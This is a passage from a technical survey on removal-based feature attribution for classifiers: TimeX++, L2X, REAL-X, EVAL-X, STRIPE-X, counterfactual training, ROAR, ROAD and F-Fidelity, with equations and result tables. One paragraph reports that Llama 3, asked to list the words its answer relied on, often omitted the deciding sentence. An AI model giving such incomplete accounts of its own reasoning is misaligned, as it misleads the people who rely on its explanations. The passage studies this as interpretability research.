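Another option is to measure the departure from the data and penalise it directly. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, do this for classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings. Their method, TimeX++, trains two networks while leaving the classifier unchanged. An extractor gives each time point a probability $\pi$ of being important and draws a mask $M$ of zeros and ones from these probabilities. A generator then turns the series $X$ and the mask into a new, more natural series $\tilde{X}$, which goes to the classifier. Training minimises

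$$\mathcal{L}_{LC} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_M + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{KL} + \mathcal{L}_{bound}).$$

The first term is small if the classifier gives $\tilde{X}$ the same label as $X$. The second restricts the mask and favours unbroken stretches of time. The third is a Kullback–Leibler penalty for leaving the data distribution. The last keeps $\tilde{X}$ close to a reference series, which has the original values where the mask is 1 and, elsewhere, values sampled from the dataset.

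Two details weaken the bottleneck. The mask penalty compares each $\pi$ with a fixed probability, 0.5 by default for attributions. With that default, a time point with $\pi = 0.05$ adds 0.71 bits to the penalty, the same as one with $\pi = 0.95$, so this part of the penalty doesn't favour small explanations. More seriously, the generator receives the whole series, including the parts that the mask removes. It could pass on information from those parts, and the classifier would then recognise the class from information that the mask doesn't show. The term $\mathcal{L}_{bound}$ discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

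Zheng and colleagues deserve credit for measuring the shift they want to avoid. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between altered and original series for four synthetic datasets. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Zeros | Average values | Values sampled from the data | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.399 | 0.325 | 0.498 | 0.060 |
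| SeqComb-MV | 0.739 | 0.455 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| LowVar | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.976 | 0.538 |

TimeX++ stays closest to the data in all four datasets, by a wide margin in the two SeqComb datasets and a very narrow one in LowVar. The ranking depends partly on the measure, so one measure isn't enough to determine whether an altered series is in distribution. On SeqComb-UV, values sampled from the data are the worst fill by this divergence but the best by maximum mean discrepancy, another standard measure, with 0.009 against 0.078 for TimeX++.

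The attributions also improved. The researchers knew which time points determine the class in the synthetic datasets, and they used a reference annotation for the heart recordings. They scored each method by the area under its precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 if the method ranks all the relevant points first. TimeX++ scored 0.891 on FreqShapes and 0.660 on the heart recordings, compared with 0.832 and 0.472 for its predecessor, TimeX.

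The distribution penalty seems to account for only part of this. Without it, the score was 0.830 on FreqShapes, which removes the whole advantage over TimeX, and 0.642 on the heart recordings, where most of the advantage remains. On SeqComb-MV, where TimeX++ had reduced the shift most, the score fell only from 0.759 to 0.748, so staying close to the data is evidently separate from finding the right time points.

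For recordings with no known correct explanation, Zheng and colleagues replaced the top-scored 10% of each series and measured how well the classifier could still separate the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On a set of brain recordings from epilepsy research, the classifier reached 0.845 when the parts TimeX++ scored highest were replaced with average values, and 0.355 when they were replaced with zeros. When randomly chosen parts were replaced instead, it reached 0.94 with either replacement. Losing information alone would not explain why the zeros made the classifier worse than chance.

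## Can a model be trained to handle incomplete inputs?

Most of the methods so far leave the trained classifier unchanged and try to give it inputs or activations that resemble those from training. The alternative is to include incomplete inputs in the training data, such as pictures with holes or sentences with missing words, so that an input with a gap is no longer an unseen input.

Researchers can train the classifier itself on incomplete inputs, or leave it unchanged and train a surrogate model to reproduce its outputs from incomplete inputs. A more ambitious design trains a selector, a network that takes the whole input and picks the few parts that matter, alongside a predictor that uses only those parts. The oldest solution is to train a separate model for every subset of the parts, which is feasible for ten survey answers but not for a photograph.

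### What a surrogate learns from random gaps

To train a surrogate $g$, one runs the classifier $f$ on an intact input, hides a random set of parts, and adjusts $g$ so that its prediction from the remaining parts $X_S$ comes closer to the classifier's output. Over many inputs, this minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,S}\left[-\sum_y f_y(X)\,\log g_y(X_S)\right].$$

Different inputs can share the same visible parts, and the surrogate has to give one answer for all of them. The answer with the lowest average penalty is the mean of the classifier's outputs:

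$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,\right].$$

This achieves conditional removal without a generative model. In the earlier two-bit example, a surrogate given only $x_2 = 1$ learns to output 0.86, the same prediction as conditional removal. One run of the surrogate replaces the average over fills, so a full map by Yi and colleagues' procedure would take about 47,000 runs instead of 377,000.

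The derivation requires hiding parts of the input without regard to its content. A selector breaks this condition because it uses the whole input to choose which parts stay visible.

### Learning to Explain

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known selector, usually called L2X. The user sets a number $k$, and the selector picks $k$ features for each input to maximise the mutual information $I(X_S; Y)$ between the chosen features and the model's answer $Y$.

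The ideal selector has a simple interpretation. For each input, it picks the set $S$ that minimises

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(y \mid x_S)},$$

the average number of bits needed to transmit the model's answer using a code designed for someone who sees only $x_S$. This sum equals the entropy of the original prediction plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p(Y \mid x_S)$ to $p(Y \mid x)$. The entropy is the same for every $S$, so the ideal selector leaves out the features with the least joint information gain.

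Nobody can calculate $p(y \mid x_S)$ directly for a typical model, so Chen, Song and colleagues replace it with a predictor network $q$ and maximise a lower bound:

$$I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(Y \mid X_S)\right] \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y \mid X_S)\right].$$

The two sides differ by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between $p$ and $q$, which can't be negative. Training then works as follows.

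1. The selector gives every feature of an input a weight.
2. A random draw based on these weights picks up to $k$ features. A smooth approximation of the draw makes it possible to train the selector by gradients.
3. Zeros replace all other features, and the predictor guesses the model's answer.
4. Both networks change their parameters to make the guess better.

After training, explaining an input takes one run of the selector, whereas LIME needs thousands of runs of the model. The predictor was also trained on zero-filled inputs throughout, so they are not unseen inputs.

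### When the choice of pixels gives the answer away

The predictor receives the positions of the chosen features as well as their values, so the selector can use position to signal the class. Suppose a selector may show one pixel of each picture. It classifies the picture, then shows the top left corner for a gull, the top right for a kite and the bottom left for an aeroplane. All three pixels are the same blue sky, but the predictor learns which class each corner stands for and gets every picture right. The explanation "the top left corner" is useless, even though the two networks have done exactly what the training rewards.

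Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this happens in practice. They trained L2X on handwritten digits with $k = 1$, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel. Choosing one of an image's 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3, so the choice of pixel can encode the digit. A separate network they trained on random subsets of pixels identified only 11.4% of the digits from the same pixels, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing.

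Jethani and colleagues also proved that such codes are optimal for a large family of methods, including INVASE, which decides separately for each feature whether to show it and pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each one shown. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution shows at most one feature. Even an empty selection can encode a class. One of their comparison methods marked certain digits by selecting few pixels or none.

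A less obvious failure is that the selector can omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In a patient with chest pain, a high level of the blood protein troponin indicates heart injury, and a heart scan is then the best guide to the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and show the predictor only the appropriate image, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. A doctor would see the image but not the troponin result that made it relevant.

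A theorem in *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that, in a broad class of cases, the selector and predictor that researchers want do not have the lowest training loss, because another pair achieves a lower loss by using the mask as a signal. More data or longer training would therefore not help, and could make the problem worse.

### Training the predictor on random subsets

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, stops the predictor from learning the selector's code. The predictor $q_\theta$ trains only on random subsets $r$, in which each feature has a 50% chance of being visible. The selector then has to find features that help this predictor:

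$$
\begin{aligned}
&\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log q_\theta(y \mid x_r)\right], \\
&\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_\beta(s \mid x)}\left[\log q_\theta(y \mid x_s) - \lambda\,|s|\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\beta$ stands for the selector's parameters and $|s|$ for the number of features it shows. The selector's choices never influence $\theta$, so the predictor cannot learn that the top left corner means "gull". *Don't be fooled* (2023) says that training on random masks prevents the surrogate from co-adapting to the explanations.

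Another network, EVAL-X, was trained in the same way to check the selections. The table shows the share of handwritten digits that each method's own predictor identified from the selected pixels, and the share that EVAL-X identified from the same pixels. BASE-X uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains its predictor together with the selector.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
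| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison with BASE-X suggests that separate training accounts for about 30 points. On synthetic data in which one feature determines which others matter, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the other methods did so in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. These rankings show that REAL-X's selections make medical sense, but a network can use a region that a radiologist would not.

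EVAL-X is not an independent test of REAL-X, because REAL-X optimises its selections against a network trained in the same way. Even so, REAL-X's own predictor does 7 points better than EVAL-X. Since the two networks had the same training objective, the selector has probably learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor.

The random subsets are also a problem because they are almost never small. With 784 pixels and a 50% chance of showing each, the number of visible pixels is nearly always within 50 of 392, so the network practically never sees a picture with one pixel, or even twenty. The figure of 11.4% for L2X may therefore be partly an artefact of testing the network on a kind of input it had not seen in training, although it is hard to believe that the value of one pixel could identify 96% of digits. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the ideal predictor may be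 difficult. They compared EVAL-X with separate models for each subset and found similar results, but this check is possible only when there are few features. First choosing at random how many pixels to show would cover small subsets better.

### A definition of encoding

The blue corners are an obvious code, but a selection can also mix real evidence with hidden information. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding precisely in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Let $E_v$ indicate whether the method selected the set of features $v$. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections the method makes, the class $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values $x_v$ are known. That is, learning that the method chose these features changes the probability of the class beyond what their values imply.

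Their simplest example has three fair, independent bits $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the class equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. A sensible-looking explanation that shows only the relevant bit, $a$ or $b$, also reveals the value of $c$ through which bit it shows. Someone who knows only that $a = 1$ should give class 1 a probability of 0.7, because there is an even chance that $a$ is irrelevant. Someone who also knows that $a$ is shown because it is the relevant bit can infer that $c = 1$ and should give class 1 a probability of 0.9.

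EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average of $\log_2 p(y \mid x_v)$, which uses only the values. The table gives the exact scores for this example.

| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the relevant bit | No | −0.47 |
| Only the relevant bit | Yes | −0.64 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.88 |
| Always $c$ | No | −1.00 |

An explanation that hides nothing gets the best score, and Puli and colleagues prove that this always holds at the optimum of EVAL-X. But if the explanation may show only one bit, the best available explanation is an encoding one. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

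REAL-X has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues used pictures divided into four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined whether the label came from the animal in the upper or the lower half. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and left out the colour in every picture. Training the predictor on random subsets prevents it from learning an arbitrary code, but the selector still receives the whole input, so its selection can depend on information it leaves out.

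Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding, namely the conditional mutual information between $E_v$ and the class:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\;\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v; y \mid x_v)\right].$$

In the three-bit example, the choice to show only the relevant bit reveals 0.147 bits of information. With $\alpha = 20$, the value used in the experiments, this explanation's score falls to −3.6, well below the scores of the two constant explanations. The measure needs two learned estimates, one of the class and one of the selection. Because $\alpha$ is so large, a small error in the selection estimate can give an honest explanation a low score.

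They also used it on explanations that a language model, Llama 3, gave for its own answers. Each text described a day and a film with one adjective each, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the film and list every word it based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective for the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. No selector was trained here, so encoding can also occur outside jointly trained networks.

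### Counterfactual training

The task model can be trained directly on incomplete inputs, without a selector or a surrogate. Hase and colleagues argue that the random seed and the model's prior shape its output on unseen inputs. In their version of this approach, which they call counterfactual training, they add a copy of every text in a batch that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. A copy of a film review may lose every word that expresses an opinion. Over many such copies, the best the model can do is learn how likely each label is given the remaining words.

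The cost was small. Across six datasets, accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average.

The benefit was much larger, with counterfactually trained copies of BERT gaining as much as 22.9 points of accuracy on incomplete texts. The choice of how to remove words also mattered much less after this training. In their comparison of five removal methods on ordinary models, the better of the mask token and blocked attention beat the next method by up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa on sentence pairs. They repeated the test on the counterfactually trained models, leaving out the average over plausible words because it would have made training too slow, and the differences between the other four methods almost disappeared. With 80% of the words gone, blocked attention was still 2.2 points better than zero vectors.

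Counterfactual training also reduced the effect of removing words. On a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence the most. Confidence fell by an average of 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for counterfactually trained ones. They conclude that it is easier to push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1 with unseen inputs. Another explanation is that a model trained on texts with missing words learns to use the remaining evidence, and so depends less on any particular word. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the training has changed the behaviour that the attributions were supposed to describe.

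Researchers disagree about whether random masking during training harms performance. Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, warn that it can do so and can hide critical features. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no drop in performance on any of 16 datasets after fine-tuning RoBERTa with masked words, and an out-of-distribution test confirmed that masked texts were in-distribution for the fine-tuned model. Language models like BERT and RoBERTa may adapt easily because their pre-training already includes the mask token, so the results for text don't guarantee that image classifiers would do as well.

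### Is it still the same model?

The main objection to these methods is that they explain a different classifier from the one being asked about. Hase and colleagues raise this objection against EVAL-X, which is separate from the model that performs the task. In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) similarly object that REAL-X finds key features for its own predictor.

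The objection is strongest when the second model learns from the true labels, as in REAL-X's experiments, because it then describes the data and need not resemble the classifier. A surrogate can instead learn from the classifier's outputs, as L2X does, and Puli and colleagues recommend this for anyone who wants to explain the model. A perfect surrogate of this kind would return the conditional average of the classifier's outputs, which Covert and colleagues prove is the only consistent extension. A real one has approximation error, and it is still open to the familiar complaint that conditional averages reflect the data as well as the model.

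Qin and colleagues use only the original classifier. Their selector picks a few small blocks of pixels, a generative model rebuilds a complete picture from them, and the classifier labels the result. Before the rebuilding, they fill the gaps with random values from the data, which makes the shape of the mask harder to recognise. However, the generative model is trained alongside the selector, partly to make the classifier give the right answer, so it could in principle learn to draw a seven whenever the selector picks a certain corner.

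A compromise is to adjust the classifier as little as possible. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) start with a copy of the original classifier and alternate between two steps. They search for the smallest region of each picture that preserves the copy's output when a flat colour covers the rest. Then they tune the copy to match its outputs on the covered pictures to those on the intact ones, with an extra loss term that keeps it close to the original. On three datasets, the copy agreed with the original on at least 99.5% of the intact pictures.

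This agreement is high, but agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't prove that two models work alike, as shown by the pair that used different but equal bits. The best evidence comes from chest X-rays in which Bhalla and colleagues planted a faint patch of noise in every healthy picture. The original classifier relied entirely on that patch, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when they moved the noise to the pneumonia pictures. The adjusted copy's explanations overlapped with the patch by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the best gradient-based method. So the adjustment preserved the original's reliance on the noise, at least in a case with one simple cue. The copy also trains on masks fitted to each picture, and nothing in the objective prevents it from learning to predict from their shapes.

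### Models built to explain themselves

The objection no longer applies if the model trained on incomplete inputs is also the one people use. Counterfactual training allows this because it produces an ordinary classifier with slightly lower accuracy. Bassan and colleagues go further and train a network to produce a prediction and an explanation together.

Their network has an extra output with a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features with scores of at least 0.5 form the explanation. In training, the network first processes the intact input, then a version in which other values replace the unselected features. The loss has three terms:

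$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{faith} + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{card}.$$

The first term rewards correct answers, the second rewards giving the same answer in both passes, and the third penalises large selections. The two passes double the compute needed for training, but producing an explanation then takes almost no extra compute.

For text, accuracy fell by less than one point. On sentence pairs, the prediction stayed the same in 96% of cases when the mask token replaced all unselected words, compared with 49% for the best method applied to an ordinary model. On film reviews, the advantage was negligible (98.05% against 97.89%), and the older method selected fewer words.

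On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The explanations contained only 0.46% of each picture, and the prediction stayed the same in 81% of cases when an adversarial search altered the other pixels. But the search could change each of those pixels by at most 0.12, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the picture remained recognisable.

The results for handwritten digits raise a more serious doubt. When random values replaced the unselected pixels, the explanations averaged 0.65% of the picture, or about five pixels, and the prediction stayed the same in 99% of cases. Five pixels seem very few for telling ten digits apart. The network learns to select and predict at the same time, the same arrangement that let L2X encode its answers, so the choice of pixels may carry part of the answer here too. With black as the fill, the explanations grew to 24% of the picture. Bassan and colleagues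 suggest that black fill pushes the network towards unseen inputs. But a selected black pixel also looks exactly like a hidden one under this fill, so the network can't use it as a signal. Running the selections through a separately trained surrogate would help decide between these two accounts.

Even without a hidden code, the explanation applies to the prediction made with missing pixels, while users normally rely on the prediction from the intact picture. The masks in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) are faithful to the masked prediction by construction, so the paper separately checks them against the unmasked classifier by adding and removing pixels. Once about 20% of the pixels had changed, the masks did better than scores from covering one region at a time.

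## How can an attribution be tested without unseen inputs?

The deletion test is the most common check on an attribution map, but like many attribution methods, it gives the model altered images unlike those it was trained on. The predicted probability may fall because these images are strange, even if the map highlighted the wrong pixels.

A method can also do well because it removes parts of the input in the same way as the test. Suppose a test paints patches grey one after another and plots the classifier's probability after each. If a method scores each patch by how far the probability falls when a grey square covers it, the patch with the largest fall comes first, so no other map can have a lower first point on the curve. If the classifier mistakes a grey square in the sky for part of an aeroplane and the probability falls, that patch of sky gets a high score, and deleting it early improves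 the method's result.

Pham and colleagues found such an advantage in text. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured it in images in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They calculated Shapley values with four fills: the dataset's average colour, a colour taken from the picture itself, patches from random training pictures, and a simple inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels. They tested each set of values with all four fills, using two measures. The set calculated with the same fill as the test scored best in six of the eight comparisons and trailed the best by at most 0.0015 in the other two.

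On the measure they recommend, the inpainting version of Shapley values led by at least 0.048 when the test also used inpainting, and came last when the test used any other fill. The choice of test could therefore determine whether a researcher concluded that inpainting improves Shapley values. All versions of Shapley values still beat the other methods in the inpainting test, where the worst version scored 0.40, the best method of any other kind scored 0.35, and a random map scores 0.

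### Retraining on the degraded pictures

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It trains a new network on the altered pictures so that they are familiar to it.

1. Calculate an attribution map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed fraction of the pixels, highest-scored first, with the average colour.
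3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy counts as better, because it suggests that the removed pixels carried the information.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network retrained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class was evidently still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

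Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on 18 attribution methods and three photograph collections, training five networks for each setting. Three popular gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels or a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the network. The same three methods had seemed to work when the networks were not retrained. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both calculate pixel scores for several noisy copies of a picture; SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did not beat random.

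To check the test itself, Hooker and colleagues built data with a known answer. Each example has 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the class depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain $z$. The vector $d$ spreads the noise $\eta$ over all 16, and $\epsilon$ is further noise. They then removed features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone, which correctly exposed the ranking as bad.

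However, some algebra shows that the original model does use the twelve "uninformative" features. Its weights are proportional to

$$a - \frac{a \cdot d}{|d|^2 + 0.01}\,d.$$

If $a$ begins with (3, 1, 1, 1) and every entry of $d$ is 1, the first four weights are about 2.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and each of the other twelve is about −0.37. The model uses the twelve features, which contain the noise $\eta$, to subtract that noise from the four that contain the signal, so removing the twelve damages its predictions. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so its accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR therefore rates the twelve features as unimportant, which is correct for the data but wrong for the model being explained.

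Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, but reply that if its accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but accuracy that stays level is hard to interpret. For example, the earlier model uses the first of two bits that are always equal. A correct map highlights the first bit, ROAR removes it, and the retrained model uses the second instead, so accuracy stays level and the correct map looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many removal fractions, since accuracy should drop suddenly once all the redundant features are gone. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR can only be used to evaluate a large set of explanations together, so a user can't use it to check whether one particular explanation is good.

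### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

A retrained network can also learn from the location of the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is in the left or right half of a picture. A perfect map highlights the object, and ROAR paints over it with a constant colour. The retrained network then finds the painted area and gets every answer right, so the map gets the worst possible result. Selectors can similarly encode answers in their choice of pixels.

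Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this leak with mutual information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the picture after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that can't be recovered from the filled picture alone. In the example, a perfect map with a constant fill gives $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, enough to identify the class. If nobody could tell where the hole had been, the result would be $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

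The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their remedy is to fill in the missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Neighbouring pixels may be missing too, so the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging.

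Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under several versions of the test. These versions removed either the highest-scored or lowest-scored pixels first, with or without retraining. The table shows how well the rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
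|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The leak explains why the two orders of removal disagreed so badly. It keeps accuracy high in both, which makes a map look worse when the highest-scored pixels are removed first and better when the lowest-scored are removed first. When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients was the worst of four related methods in the first order and the best in the second. With the new fill, it was the best in both.

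Since retraining now makes little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues leave it out and call the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network, which answers the main objection to ROAR. But it fills large holes with a smooth blur, so the images can still look unlike photographs. ROAD's rankings agree well with those from retrained networks, which suggests that this rarely changes the ranking, at least for the eight gradient-based methods compared.

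### Blurred maps do better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both tests. They blurred finished attribution maps, without looking at the picture or the network again. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, such a step can't add information about the source of a signal:

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X).$$

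Here $X$ is the image, $A$ the original attribution map, $\tilde{A}$ the blurred map, and $Z$ the network and attribution method together. Yet Gaussian blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. A second smoothing filter did almost as well.

This alone doesn't prove that the tests are faulty. Blurring averages out noise, so it can make the information in a map easier to use without adding any. Song and colleagues' comparison of two random baselines is stronger evidence. One removes scattered pixels at random, and the other removes a random rectangle of the same area. On a collection of bird photographs, with half of each picture removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with the first baseline and 28% with the second. The rectangle is chosen without reference to the network or the picture, but it destroys more information because neighbouring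 pixels, which carry similar information, are removed together.

Across attribution methods, the roughness of the masks accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Comparing a smooth map with scattered random pixels is therefore unfair, and a random baseline should have the same texture as the map.

The same bias probably affected an earlier comparison of information bottleneck methods. Zhang and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that Information Bottleneck Attribution and their own InputIBA performed slightly worse than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which produce smooth maps. They suspected that smoothness explained the gap. After they smoothed InputIBA's maps, it performed about as well as those two. All four methods were well ahead of Integrated Gradients. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients scored highest did not reduce accuracy until 70% of the image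 was gone.

### Forty ways to remove a patch

Blücher and colleagues examined how much the ranking of attribution methods depends on how patches are removed. They combined five fills, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 versions of the deletion test, then used each to rank the same methods on 100 ImageNet pictures. Removing the most influential patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least influential first produced 23. The table shows the order of three methods in four of the tests. Saliency uses the plain gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network's layers.

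| Fill | Removed first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set patches | Most influential | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Training-set patches | Least influential | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most influential | LRP | Saliency | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least influential | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Saliency |

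Integrated Gradients ranks first in half of these tests and last in the other half. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a particular method could pick a test that favours it.

To compare the fills, they measure how far the altered pictures lie outside what the classifier can handle. Their score $R$ removes the $n$ patches of a picture in a random order $\pi$ and averages the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat{y}$ along the way:

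$$R = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} p(\hat{y} \mid x_{\pi,s})\right],$$

where $x_{\pi,s}$ is the picture with the first $s$ patches replaced. A high $R$ means that the classifier still recognises the picture with much of it gone, which they take as a sign that its outputs are reliable.

Diffusion fills consistently scored highest. Patches from other training pictures scored badly because their content contradicts the rest of the picture, although each patch is natural on its own. The results also depend on the classifier. One version of ResNet50, trained with a more elaborate modern procedure, had learned to ignore patches of constant colour and stayed confident even when they covered much of the picture, although a person would have judged such pictures very unnatural.

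A high $R$ may mean that the fill is harmless or that it left in the information it was meant to remove. A fill that repaints the removed object also keeps the probability high, as LaMa's would have done when it restored the rose hips.

The score does explain much of the disagreement between the two orders of removal. If $R$ is 0.2, a map that removes the most influential patches first can improve on random removal by at most 0.2, since the area under the curve can't fall below zero. A map that removes the least influential first has room to improve by 0.8. Each order separates good maps from bad ones only when it has enough room. Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements together. With $A_{\text{most}}$ and $A_{\text{least}}$ for the two areas,

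$$(R - A_{\text{most}}) + (A_{\text{least}} - R) = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}.$$

The random baseline $R$ cancels out. The resulting measure, the symmetric relevance gain, reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 tests to seven. The remaining disagreements concerned only neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

The subtraction removes the average effect of a strange fill, but not effects that depend on which patches are missing, such as a grey square that resembles an aeroplane only against the sky. Agreement between tests also doesn't prove that they are correct, because 40 tests can share a bias. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (2024) reports that how a method divides up the picture and spreads the scores over the pixels affects its results more than how it calculates the scores.

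### Removing less, and training for it

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine two ways of reducing the shift. They first fine-tune the classifier on inputs with randomly chosen gaps, which cover at most a fraction $\beta$ of the input. The gaps don't depend on any attribution method, so one fine-tuned classifier can test all of them and the shape of a gap reveals nothing about the class. The test then removes only a random part of the highest-scored features and never exceeds the limit used in fine-tuning. For an input of $d$ features, of which the $s$ highest-scored form the explanation, the fraction of the explanation that the test removes is

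$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\; \frac{\beta d}{s}\right),$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction the user asked for. With 1,000 pixels, $\beta = 0.1$, an explanation of 400 pixels and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$, the test would normally remove 200 pixels, but the limit reduces this to 100.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took maps from a good method and replaced growing shares of them with noise. Noisier maps should do worse, so a sound test should rank the maps by how much noise they contain. The table shows the results for removing the highest-scored pixels from small photographs. A correlation of −1 means that the test ranked the maps perfectly, and +1 means that it reversed the order. R-Fidelity is an earlier test with random partial removal but no fine-tuning.

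| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.69 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | −0.83 | 0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

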